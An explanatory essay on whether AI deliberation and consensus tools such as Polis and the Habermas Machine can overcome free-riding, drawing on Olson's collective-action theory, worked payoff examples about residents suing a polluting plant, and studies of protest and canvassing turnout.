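# Whether AI Deliberation and Consensus Tools Can Overcome Free-Riding

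## Disagreement and free-riding as separate obstacles to acting together

Collective action is joint effort by several people towards something they all want. It can fail because they disagree about what to do, or because, even when they agree, each of them would rather leave the work and expense to the others. Consensus tools, such as the online platform Polis, address disagreement by gathering many people's opinions and finding or writing statements that most of them endorse. Some use an AI mediator, a language model that drafts a group statement and revises it after the members criticise it. People who reach agreement this way may still not contribute to what they agreed on.

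Ten people live on a hypothetical street beside a chemical plant, and its fumes reach all their homes. The firm that owns the plant runs it almost entirely with AI systems. The residents want to sue. A court order against the fumes would clean the air for every home, including the homes of people who gave the lawyer nothing. The order is therefore a public good, which is a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. A contribution is anything a person gives up or risks to help provide the good. Here it is money, but it could also be time or exposure to punishment. Free-riding is wanting a public good and enjoying it while leaving others to provide it. A resident who gives nothing because he thinks the suit is a mistake is disagreeing rather than free-riding.

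Suppose each of the ten residents has $20, and every dollar given to the fund buys legal work worth 30 cents to each of them, or $3 in total. If everyone gives everything, the fund holds $200 and each resident ends with $60. If nobody gives, each keeps $20. If nine give and one withholds, the fund holds $180, which is worth $54 to each resident, and the one who withheld ends with $74. Whatever the others do, giving $20 brings the giver back only $6, so each resident is $14 better off withholding. This is a free-rider problem, in which each person does better by not contributing, even when sure that the others will. The payoffs stay the same even if all ten residents sign a statement that everyone should give, and mean it.

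The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two ways such a situation can end: free-riding proper, where some people pay and others enjoy the result, and non-production, where nobody pays and so nothing is produced. To an outsider, a street where the residents wanted the lawsuit but all kept their $20 looks much like one where nobody wanted it.

David Hume described both obstacles in 1739–40, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, he wrote, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people will find it hard to "concert so complicated a design" and harder still to carry it out, since each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest. Consensus tools help with the first difficulty, agreeing on a plan.

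### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson gave the argument its standard modern form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that if people rationally pursue their own interests, those who share an interest will not organise to pursue it, at least in large groups. Social scientists of his day commonly assumed that they would, and many writers thought this followed from the same premise.

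Olson begins by observing that any common aim is a public good for the group that shares it, as higher wages are for the members of a union and a tariff is for the firms in an industry. Those who pay for the good cannot keep it from those who do not, so a member who acts alone bears the whole cost and receives a fraction of the benefit. He has reason to provide the good by himself only if his fraction of the group's gain (F) is larger than the cost (C) divided by that gain (V), or F > C/V. On the street, each resident's fraction is one tenth, and a dollar of cost yields three dollars for the group. Nobody pays, because one tenth is less than C/V, which is one third.

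Unequal shares can change the result. If one resident owned most of the land and took 40 per cent of the benefit, each dollar would return her $1.20. She would fund the suit alone, and her neighbours would benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and called a group with such a member "privileged".

A resident might still pay because he fears that the others will stop if he stops. Olson thought this could go either way in groups of moderate size, where one missing payment noticeably raises everyone else's bill. In a large group, one missing payment has no noticeable effect, so nobody reacts to it and this fear gives no reason to pay. Olson concluded that rational members of a large group will not contribute voluntarily, "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good". Ostrom, in *Collective Action and the Evolution of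 Social Norms*, notes that this claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Olson gave three reasons why larger groups fare worse:

- Each member's share of the benefit shrinks, so the reward for helping shrinks with it.
- It becomes less likely that any one member, or any handful of members, gains enough to carry the cost for everyone.
- The cost of organising rises, because there are more people to find, inform and bargain with.

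The shrinking share is the weakest of these. It applies when members divide a fixed benefit, such as an award of damages, but not when they share clean air. If the street had a hundred homes and each dollar still brought 30 cents to every home, the total gain per dollar would rise from $3 to $30 and each resident's own return would not shrink. In *Paradox of Group Size*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver sides with empirical research against Olson on this point, and finds the research unsurprising because larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. Size may well be less of a handicap than Olson thought, but each resident still gains $14 by withholding a contribution.

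Olson also extended his conclusion to unselfish people. He argued that a farmer who cared only about other farmers would still not cut his output to raise prices, because nobody would notice the effect, and he compared such a sacrifice to fighting a flood with a pail. In the street example, however, a resident who valued her neighbours' money as her own would give $20 because it would become $60. The total benefit would still be $60 if it were spread over a million people, even though none of them would notice their share. Olson's extension therefore depends on the assumption that benefits too small to notice count for nothing, which is hard to defend.

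Olson's best evidence was that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary payments, even though governments can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and their citizens need the law and order they provide. His remedy was the "selective incentive", a private reward or penalty that depends on whether the individual member has contributed. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) lists selective incentives and small group size as two conditions, either of which can make collective action possible.

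In the passage most directly relevant to consensus tools, Olson complained that writers on groups often treated the degree of consensus as the only thing that decided whether a group would act. He accepted that disagreement hurts a group's prospects, but he assumed perfect consensus throughout his analysis so that any remaining failure had to come from the members' incentives. He urged his readers to keep the two obstacles separate.

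### Two other versions of the lawsuit

Not every failure to act under full agreement is a free-rider problem. Change the lawyer's terms and the residents face a different difficulty.

Suppose the case needs a retainer of $200, which requires $20 from each of the ten residents, and the lawyer spends what she receives on preparation and returns nothing if the fund falls short. A funded suit is worth $60 to each resident. A resident who is sure the other nine will give should also give, since he ends with $60 by giving and $20 by withholding. If he expects even one of them to hold back, he should keep his money. This is a coordination problem, a situation in which each person wants to act if enough others do. The obstacle is uncertainty about the others, so information alone could solve the problem. Giving leaves a resident better off on average only if the chance that all nine neighbours give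 is above one in three. If he judges each neighbour separately, he needs to be about 89 per cent sure of every one of them.

The version that needs all ten residents is a pure coordination problem only as long as nobody holds out for payment. Olson noted that when a scheme needs every member, each can refuse to join until the others pay him. A resident who knows the suit will fail without him might ask for a payment before he signs.

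Suppose instead that six contributions of $20 are enough, with the other terms unchanged. If exactly five of his neighbours give, a resident does better by giving too, because his contribution decides whether the suit goes ahead. If six or more give without him, he keeps his $20, benefits from the suit and ends with $80. The outcome is stable if nobody gives or if exactly six do, and there are 210 ways to choose six people out of ten. All ten residents can agree that the suit should go ahead and still disagree about which six should pay, because each hopes to be one of the four who don't.

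The table shows what one resident ends with in each version, first if he gives his $20 and then if he withholds it.

| What the other nine do | Every dollar helps | All ten needed | Six needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine give | $60 / $74 | $60 / $20 | $60 / $80 |
| Exactly five give | $36 / $50 | $0 / $20 | $60 / $20 |
| None give | $6 / $20 | $0 / $20 | $0 / $20 |

The "every dollar helps" column is the only one in which withholding is better in every row. In the other two columns, a resident's best choice depends on what he believes about his neighbours, and a consensus tool might change those beliefs.

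### An opponent without the same problem

The firm in this example is a unified opponent, meaning a state or firm whose AI systems do most of its work under one direction, so that it does not need many people to cooperate. An organisation staffed by people has a version of the residents' problem among its staff. Olson's example was the large business partnership, in which each partner receives a fixed share of the earnings whether or not he works hard, and so has little reason to work hard. The plant's AI systems have no such share and no money of their own, so one that drafts the firm's legal defence does not give up $20 that it could have kept.

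This is because one owner directs the firm's systems, not because the firm uses AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that agents from different providers, serving users with different goals, can free-ride on one another. The contrast with the residents also assumes that the firm's systems pursue the aim their owner sets. If they do, the firm can pay for its defence with one decision, while the residents need up to ten.

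### The argument under test

Olson's separation of consensus from incentives suggests an argument about the new tools:

1. Consensus tools change what people believe and which statements they endorse.
2. They do not change what a person gains by withholding a contribution.
3. That gain drives free-riding.
4. Resisting a unified opponent is largely a free-rider problem for a dispersed population.
5. Consensus tools therefore do not suffice for such resistance.

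This argument is a reconstruction from Olson, who wrote decades before the tools existed. Among writers on AI and democracy, Peixoto (2025) comes close to it in *The Algorithmic Hand*, writing that current systems "help publics reason together but stop short of helping publics act together". His main explanation, however, is that representative institutions answer to wealthy interests more than to majorities. He cites the stalled progress of universal background checks for gun ownership in the United States, which have broad bipartisan support. He also names free-riding as an obstacle, and imagines public ledgers of donations and door-knocking that would let people contribute because they can see others contributing. He says none of the systems he imagines exists at scale.

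Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han similarly object in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* that research on AI and deliberation treats citizens as disinterested individuals and neglects the lasting organisations in which people bargain over their interests. They cite ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of congregations, Islamic centres, child-care centres and campus groups that helped to pass a large package of social legislation in 2023. Olson thought that social pressure works mainly among people who know each other, and that it can move a large group only if the group is a federation of small ones. On that account, ISAIAH had a structure through which social pressure could work, which a list of agreed statements lacks, though the example alone cannot show that this structure made the difference.

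People who build consensus tools can accept that common ground may be necessary for collective action but not enough to produce it. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong about an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, reports that the researchers behind the system described common ground as "a precursor to collective action".

Premise 2 looks secure if the gain from withholding is only money, but less secure once shame and reputation count. Olson classed guilt and social disapproval as selective incentives when they fall only on those who withhold. If signing a group statement makes a resident ashamed to keep his $20, and the shame outweighs the $14, the tool has changed his gain from withholding. Premise 2 also covers only tools that do no more than help people agree. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches on the same forum, describes AI that would help groups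 "hold each other to account". Software that told the whole street who had paid would act on incentives directly.

Premise 3 takes its strong claim from the zero contribution thesis. If many people give when giving costs them money, the gain from withholding cannot fully explain what they do. Olson declined to explain any of his cases by moral motives, partly because nobody can prove what motivated a given person, so he leaves open how strong those motives are.

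In the lawsuit example, premise 4 depends on how the lawyer charges. The residents face the free-rider problem if the lawyer bills by the hour and each extra hour helps a little, but they face the coordination problem if the lawyer asks for a fixed retainer that all ten must fund. In the second case, confidence in one another would be enough for them to act together.

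## What AI deliberation and consensus tools do, and what has been measured

Whether a consensus tool could give the residents that confidence depends on what it collects from them and what it gives back. Polis collects votes on short statements and shows participants a map of opinion. The Habermas Machine turns written opinions into a paragraph that most of the group should be willing to endorse. Good evidence shows that such tools find agreement, but there is very little evidence about what people do afterwards.

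### How Polis works

Polis dates from 2012, and people have since used it in thousands of policy-related conversations, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, who belong to the organisations behind the software, give the fullest account of its method in *Polis* (2021).

An organiser posts an open question, such as "What should happen with the chemical plant?", and usually adds a few starting statements. Participants see other people's statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who thinks something is missing can add a short statement for the others to vote on. Nobody can reply to a statement, so it is hard to take the conversation off topic. The order is partly random, but the software favours statements that are new, that many people agree with, or that help to tell one camp from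 another.

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes. It then applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which people's votes differ most, and keeps the top two. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map, close to people who voted similarly.

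Next, a clustering algorithm sorts the points into opinion groups. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that makes members most alike within groups and most different between them. Polis processes only the votes, not the text of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without any changes.

The last step is to find statements that every group tends to accept. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, the software takes the number of agree votes plus 1 and divides it by the number of all votes plus 2. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

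score = (agrees in group 1 + 1) / (votes in group 1 + 2) × (agrees in group 2 + 1) / (votes in group 2 + 2) × …

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half for a group that has not voted yet and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme score.

Suppose 96 people who live near the plant use Polis. They fall into a group of 78 who mostly want the plant gone and a group of 18 who mostly want it to stay, and all of them vote on three statements.

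| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | All 96 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant should close | 77 of 78 agree | 3 of 18 agree | 83% | 78/80 × 4/20 = 0.195 |
| The firm should fit better filters | 59 of 78 agree | 13 of 18 agree | 75% | 60/80 × 14/20 = 0.525 |
| Everyone nearby should give $20 for independent air tests | 71 of 78 agree | 17 of 18 agree | 92% | 72/80 × 18/20 = 0.81 |

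Closing the plant has more supporters than fitting filters, but it scores far lower because the smaller group rejects it. The Computational Democracy Project intended that one small group united against a statement could keep it from scoring well. The air tests score highest. Their score would be the same if none of the 88 people who agreed ever gave a dollar, because voting "agree" takes one click and doesn't commit the voter to anything.

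The score also doesn't measure how much people care. In the version that Small and colleagues describe, participants cannot mark a statement as important to them, so somebody who would pay $20 for air tests and somebody who would pay nothing cast the same vote. Scores from different conversations also can't be compared directly, because they depend on the number of groups. Three-quarters support in every group gives about 0.56 with two groups but about 0.24 with five. Some researchers avoid this by taking the lowest agreement rate in any group instead of multiplying the rates, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) does. Under that rule, the three statements would score roughly 17, 72 and 91 per cent, in the same order as before.

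### How the Habermas Machine works

Polis can only pick out statements that a participant has already written. The Habermas Machine writes new ones. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Its participants write their own opinions, unlike those of Habermolt, a later system in which AI delegates deliberate for them. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes and runs as follows:

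1. Each member of a small group, usually five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, going by what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software runs this simulated election several times, so that the members have several statements to look at.
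5. The members rate and rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The model writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members rank these too.
7. The members say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidate statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes the preferences form a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method then compares the chains of victories that connect each pair of statements. A chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory, and the statement with the stronger chain to the other ranks higher. Near-copies of a statement do not split the vote under this rule, which is useful when one model has written 16 candidates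 from the same five opinions.

A later paper about the system, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the system's success in winning endorsement to the simulated election. The researchers also trained the system to win endorsement, tuning the smaller model on earlier participants' rankings of statements and the larger one on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The training did not reward statements for leading people to act on them.

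### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They were evaluating their own system, but they registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance and included several useful controls.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's advantage was modest, and none of the mediators was a professional. How it would do against professionals is an open question.

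The criticisms helped. Across three main sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might like a statement better after putting more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everybody wrote criticisms but the machine received them only some of the time. Groups still ranked the statements higher when the machine had received the criticisms.

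Participants also stated their positions before and after the discussions. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the shares of its members on each side of an issue, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five where everyone takes a side, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first main set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

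Reading and rating each other's opinions without a mediator did not change participants' agreement in 75 further groups. Groups converged somewhat when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the quality of a statement of common ground matters more than who or what wrote it. Participants reported no change of view in 60 per cent of rounds and a move towards the group in 30 per cent.

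A mediator could raise agreement simply by writing down what the majority thinks. To check for this, the researchers placed each opinion and each group statement on a numerical scale from "agree" to "disagree" on the question. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, and the criticisms raised it to 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own positions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent and the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

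The researchers then repeated the exercise with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, support for a higher minimum wage from 77 to 85 per cent, and support for reaching net zero emissions from 75 to 80 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The prison result is statistically strong, while the other two are more marginal. A government would have to carry out all three policies, and participants who came to support net zero did not have to pay anything towards it.

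The groups in these experiments had at most five members. For larger populations, Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that the machine could work in layers. With a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, for example, it would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. The researchers also warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups may produce short, bland statements. Such statements could easily leave out who pays, since naming the six residents who should fund the lawsuit would lose several endorsements.

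### What the studies counted as success

The studies of consensus tools differ in how they measure success, but their measures have a good deal in common:

- Tessler and colleagues measured how strongly people endorsed a statement, how they ranked it, how good they and outside judges thought it was, and what position people took on the issue before and after.
- *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Polis vote in Taiwan followed by a meeting. Its "Consensus Index" is the share of answers that match the majority's answer.
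- *PolicyCraft* (2024) tested software that helps people write policies by discussing concrete cases. It measured how evenly votes on each policy split, from 0 when everybody votes the same way to 1 when half vote each way. Participants also rated how easily they could understand why people agreed or disagreed with each other.
- *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* used the lowest agreement rate among groups as its stand-in for consensus.
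- Gelauff and colleagues, whose 2023 study of an automated moderator Tessler and colleagues summarise, asked people whether the discussion had been valuable and whether they had learned from it.

All of these are answers to questions, and people lose nothing by giving them, so none is a contribution. The article on the Habermas Machine reports no donations, pledges or volunteering after the discussions. The researchers paid participants more than the living wage, which is normal and proper in such research, so even the time people spent deliberating was not a sacrifice for the group.

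Tessler and colleagues tested whether AI could help people find common ground and found that it could. The experiments were designed to answer only that question, so it is a mistake to treat the result as evidence about collective action.

A test of free-riding would not be hard to add. After the discussion, the researchers could give each member $20 to keep or put into a fund for something the group had just endorsed, with the same payoffs as on the street. If members of the mediated groups gave more than members of the groups that only read each other's opinions, the tool would have reduced free-riding. Equal giving would mean it had changed only what people say they want. Economists have long run similar experiments on ordinary conversation.

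### A necessary condition and a sufficient one

Ekeoma Uzogara's editorial summary of Tessler's Habermas Machine paper in *Science* opened with the words "To act collectively, groups must reach agreement". This means that agreement is necessary for collective action, but it is easy to misread as saying that agreement is sufficient, so that groups act once they agree. The paper itself leans slightly toward the second reading. Its discussion makes the careful claim that common ground is a precursor to collective action, but its summary calls the machine a promising tool for "promoting collective action".

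The tool's effect on action depends on how often groups become unanimous, which the experiments estimate, and on how often unanimous groups act, which they do not. Suppose that a group acts only if all its members are on the same side, and that one in ten such groups goes on to act. Raising unanimity from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, as the machine did in the first set of groups, would then raise the share of groups that act from about 2.3 to 3.9 per cent. If nine in ten unanimous groups acted, the share would rise from about 21 to 35 per cent. Even this calculation favours the tool, because it assumes that people who have only just come round are as willing to contribute as people who agreed from the start.

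Agreement is not always necessary either. The landowner who would receive 40 per cent of the benefit from the lawsuit would fund it without asking anyone, and a government can tax people who object. The sentence is most plausible for groups like the ten residents, who have no rich member and no power to tax, and even a shared aim does not solve the problem for them.

### Whether endorsement binds anyone

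The builders of the Habermas Machine do not claim that endorsement creates an obligation. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that the system "is not intended to produce binding policies on its own" and describe its statements as proposals that people can then revise, approve or reject.

An endorsement may also show less agreement than it seems to. "Common ground" here means propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. Somebody might endorse a statement because it fairly describes the group's disagreement. For example, a resident who doubts that suing is worth the money could honestly endorse "most of us want to sue, and some of us doubt that it is worth the money."

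The 2026 paper mentions "meta-consensus", where people accept an outcome as legitimate because they reached it fairly, even if they still disagree with it. Defenders of AI mediation can argue that these people might feel they ought to do their share, but accepting a decision often means only not opposing it. That is enough for a government, which can collect the money through taxes, but not for the residents on the street, who need each other to contribute.

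The machine's design probably weakens any such pull. Participants deal only with the mediator, which frees them from social pressure and lets them be candid. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this also leaves little room for trust, empathy and reciprocity to develop, and that a policy with support in principle may fail in practice if the participants do not trust one another. The process also does not need to attach names to opinions. A resident who endorses the fund anonymously and then keeps his $20 has broken no promise that his neighbours know about, so they cannot shame him for it.

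The paper also leaves open whether people would deliberate in good faith with real political stakes. The machine's method assumes that participants write what they think. In the experiments they had no reason to do otherwise, since nothing they wrote could hurt them.

### Who carried out the results, and who paid

Outside the laboratory, people have used consensus tools on questions that do involve money and rules. The best-known case is vTaiwan, where online deliberation leads to face-to-face meetings and eventually to law. In 2015 its organisers used Polis to discuss regulating the ride-hailing company Uber. Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and 1,238 of them cast enough votes for the analysis. They split into one group for Uber and one against. Small and colleagues report that both groups nonetheless supported fair regulation and requiring drivers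 to carry liability insurance.

A driver can sincerely agree that all drivers should have insurance and still save money by going without. If the requirement becomes law, the penalty for breaking it is one of Olson's selective incentives. The government may have learned from the tool which rule people would accept, but the state's power to punish is what deals with drivers who would rather not pay. It is also uncertain whether such a rule will become law, and Small and colleagues quote other researchers who see turning such opinions into policy and legislation as the key difficulty. Taiwan's process also depended on an earlier collective act that demanded much more of its participants. Its founders set it up in response to the Sunflower Movement, the 2014 protests in which students occupied the legislature.

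In 2025, Warren County in Kentucky asked the residents of Bowling Green what their city should be like in 2050. The National Association of Counties' County News reports that the county worked with InnoEngine, a local firm, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google. According to PBS, nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city, cast more than a million votes in 33 days on ideas such as parks, affordable housing and public transit. Google's Gemini models then helped turn the results into a report. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* highlights one outcome, that 83 per cent of the residents surveyed believed the report would lead to a better plan.

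Participants cast more than 125 votes each on average, and these votes are the closest thing to a contribution in any of these cases. A better city plan is a public good, and thousands of people spent time on it while nine-tenths of the city did not. But they did so before any agreement existed, so their votes cannot show that agreement makes people contribute. People may also enjoy voting on their neighbours' ideas, and they are less likely to enjoy other kinds of contribution, such as paying a lawyer.

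The county is now responsible for carrying out the result. According to its planning staff's *Summer 2026 Newsletter*, they and InnoEngine have sorted the million data points into the categories of the official plan and are now drafting goals and objectives with groups of participants. More than a year after the vote, the county has a clearer picture of what people want but no finished plan. If it builds a park, it can use tax money, and residents who voted for the park cannot withhold their share. When a government with the power to tax carries out the result, the case does not test free-riding, because residents cannot choose whether to contribute.

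In a more recent trial in London, residents are also advising a body that can already pay for the service they discuss and collect the money from them. The trial covers adult social care, a council service, and is part of Waves, a €1 million digital democracy project that the think tank Demos is running with Camden Council and several partners. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, Demos' account of the trial as it stood in early 2026, reports that more than 1,200 residents had said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. A representative group of 41 then discussed the subject online and sent its ideas back to the wider public for comment. Demos considers relationships between participants central to good deliberation, and it found that several would have liked to see each other during the audio-only sessions.

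These projects lower the cost of organising, one of Olson's three handicaps of large groups. Google Cloud estimates that its software saved 28 days of analysis and writing in Warren County. In September 2026 Google announced support for a programme that lets local governments hold such conversations at no operational cost. PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026) names Chattanooga, Riverside and Kitchener among the cities with similar projects. Cheaper conversation helps groups that could not otherwise afford to organise, but it does not reduce what they must pay for the park or the lawsuit itself.

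A national project that grew out of Bowling Green is closer to the case of a group with no government behind it. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute wanted to take the idea to the whole country, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*. PBS reports that they recruited about 2,500 Americans, drawn from every congressional district, to talk about the country's future. Neither organisation can tax Americans or pass a law, so if the participants agree on something that costs money, somebody else will have to choose to pay for it.

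## When agreement is enough to produce action

When the lawsuit needs all ten residents to pay, they face a coordination problem, and reliable information that the others will pay could be enough to get each of them to do so. If resistance to a firm or a government is usually a coordination problem of this kind, consensus tools could achieve far more than Olson's argument suggests.

Social scientists disagree about whether people are more likely to act when they expect others to. Most of their evidence concerns protest, and Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe the disagreement in *Protests as Strategic Games*. Writers who follow Olson treat the result of a protest as a public good, so a person who expects a large crowd has more reason to stay at home. Much recent theory instead assumes that this person is more likely to join, because a large protest is safer and more likely to succeed.

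### Common knowledge and hidden opinions

Suppose two residents, Ana and Ben, would each stand at the plant's gate with a sign if the other did, but neither would stand there alone. A friend tells Ana that Ben is willing. She may still stay at home, because Ben might not know that she is willing too. If another friend tells Ben about Ana, each knows the other is willing, but neither knows that the other has found out. A meeting where both speak up removes this doubt. Their willingness is then common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on.

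Around 2000, the political scientist Michael Chwe modelled collective action as requiring people to know that others have the same information they do. This helps explain why a public meeting or broadcast can move people to act when the same news, passed on privately, does not. A consensus tool is therefore more likely to produce action if neighbours see the results on a shared page, and know that the others have seen them too, than if each receives the same results in a private email.

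People may also misjudge what their neighbours want because the neighbours hide it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's private wants in public because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everybody. Citizens who disliked their governments praised them in public, and each could take the others' praise as a sign that few people shared his dislike.

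A tool that collects opinions anonymously and publishes the totals could correct that mistake. Anonymity weakens any pressure on people to contribute, but it helps here because people who are afraid to speak may still be willing to vote.

How much such a tool reveals depends on how much people are hiding. Cantoni and colleagues measured this among students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2016. They asked 790 students directly about four political attitudes. Another 786 saw the attitudes mixed into lists and reported only how many items they agreed with, so the researchers could estimate support without learning any one student's answer. When asked directly, 92 per cent had an unfavourable view of the Chinese Communist Party, and the estimate from the lists was nearly the same. Support for using violence to win political rights was 22 per cent when students were asked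 directly and about 39 per cent in the lists. An anonymous poll would therefore have revealed a good deal of hidden support for violence, but little about the Party that these students weren't already willing to say.

### A cascade of ten people

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published the standard model of how one person's action sets off another's. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of other people who must be taking part before they join.

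Suppose the residents are considering a protest at the gate, and their thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. All ten want the protest, but nobody will go first, so nobody goes. Then one of the two residents with a threshold of 1 loses patience and becomes willing to stand there alone. The other sees her and joins. Two people are enough to bring out the resident whose threshold is 2, and the crowd grows this way until it includes all ten. The protest happened because one person changed her mind, a change that would hardly show up in a survey of the street.

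A small change in one person's threshold can also stop a cascade. If the resident with a threshold of 5 needed six people instead, the crowd would stop growing at five. Two groups with almost identical opinions can therefore behave completely differently, and the average opinion alone is not enough to predict which will act.

Kuran combined thresholds with hidden opinions. In his account, a person's revolutionary threshold is the amount of open opposition at which hiding her views becomes harder to bear than the risk of showing them. Once a few people show their views, others follow, and a government's apparent support can collapse quickly.

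Publishing opinions can start a cascade even if nobody's threshold changes. Suppose the ten residents have their original thresholds, but each has kept quiet and thinks he is alone. A consensus tool then shows, on a page that the whole street reads, that all ten want a protest. If each resident takes this to mean that the other nine will come, that expectation meets every threshold and all ten go. Less confidence would also be enough. If the two residents with thresholds of 1 each expect one other person to come, both will go, and the rest will follow as they see the crowd grow.

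Residents who want a protest may not come to it. Each knows that wanting one has never been enough to make him go to the gate. He may assume the same is true of his neighbours, in which case the page changes nothing.

### What a tool would have to publish

A tool could fill this gap by asking about action as well as opinion. It would ask each resident how many others would have to come before he came, then publish the answers as a schedule. The table shows part of the schedule for the original thresholds, and for the same street with one resident's threshold raised from 5 to 6.

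| Others expected at the gate | Willing to come, original thresholds | Willing to come, one threshold raised from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

With the raised threshold, a protest that grows one person at a time stops at five. The residents can see from the bottom row that all ten would come if each expected the other nine, so they can avoid stopping at five by arriving together at six o'clock on Saturday. An opinion poll would not reveal this, because it would show ten people in favour on each street.

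Polis could collect such a schedule without new software. One participant could write "I would come on Saturday if 50 others came", and another could write the same sentence with 200. The votes on each statement would show how many people would come on that condition.

People would also have to believe the schedule. In June 2016, 17 per cent of the Hong Kong students said they planned to join a march on 1 July or were more likely than not to go. Only 3 per cent later reported going. Turnout across the city was also lower than the students expected, perhaps because a bookseller due to lead the march withdrew that morning out of fear for his safety. Even so, a tool that presented these plans as a forecast would have overstated the students' turnout more than fivefold.

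The cascade model also assumes that protesters attract more protesters. A resident who would join five others at the gate would also join nine, rather than stay home because nine seemed enough. This assumption rules out free-riding, so the model can't be used to show that free-riding is absent from real protests.

### How people react to news of other people's plans

Cantoni and colleagues tested this assumption on the same march, which is held each year on the anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China. A week beforehand, they asked students whether they planned to go. They also offered the students money for accurate guesses of how many others in the study planned to go and how many actually would. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true share who planned to go, 17 per cent. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The three surveys were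 completed by 1,234 students.

Of the students, 873 had guessed below 17 per cent. Those in this group who heard the actual figure expected student turnout to be about 4.5 percentage points higher than those who didn't hear it. The other 361 had guessed too high, and hearing the figure lowered their forecasts by about 9.5 points. The table shows how many students in each group marched, calculated from the researchers' reported percentages.

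| First guess about others' plans | Heard the true figure | Did not hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) |
| Too high | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of their classmates planned to march than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. This is the reverse of a cascade. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's chance of marching by roughly half a point, although the researchers warn against taking that estimate too literally.

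Only 37 students in the experiment marched, and the fall among those who had guessed too low is only marginally significant. The rise among those who had guessed too high is much clearer. It is also hard to attribute to other motives, because a student who wanted to please the researchers, or who took other people's plans as a sign that the cause was good, would have been less likely to march after learning that fewer people planned to.

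Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2023), in *Political Activists as Free Riders*, found the same pattern among people who had already chosen to work for the same side. In a nationwide experiment with a major European party during a national election, they studied canvassers, volunteers who go out to win over voters. They truthfully told a random selection of them how many of their peers intended to canvass. Canvassers who learned that more peers were taking part than they had believed planned to canvass less, and did less of it. The researchers found evidence that free-riding was a motive, though motives varied a good deal among activists.

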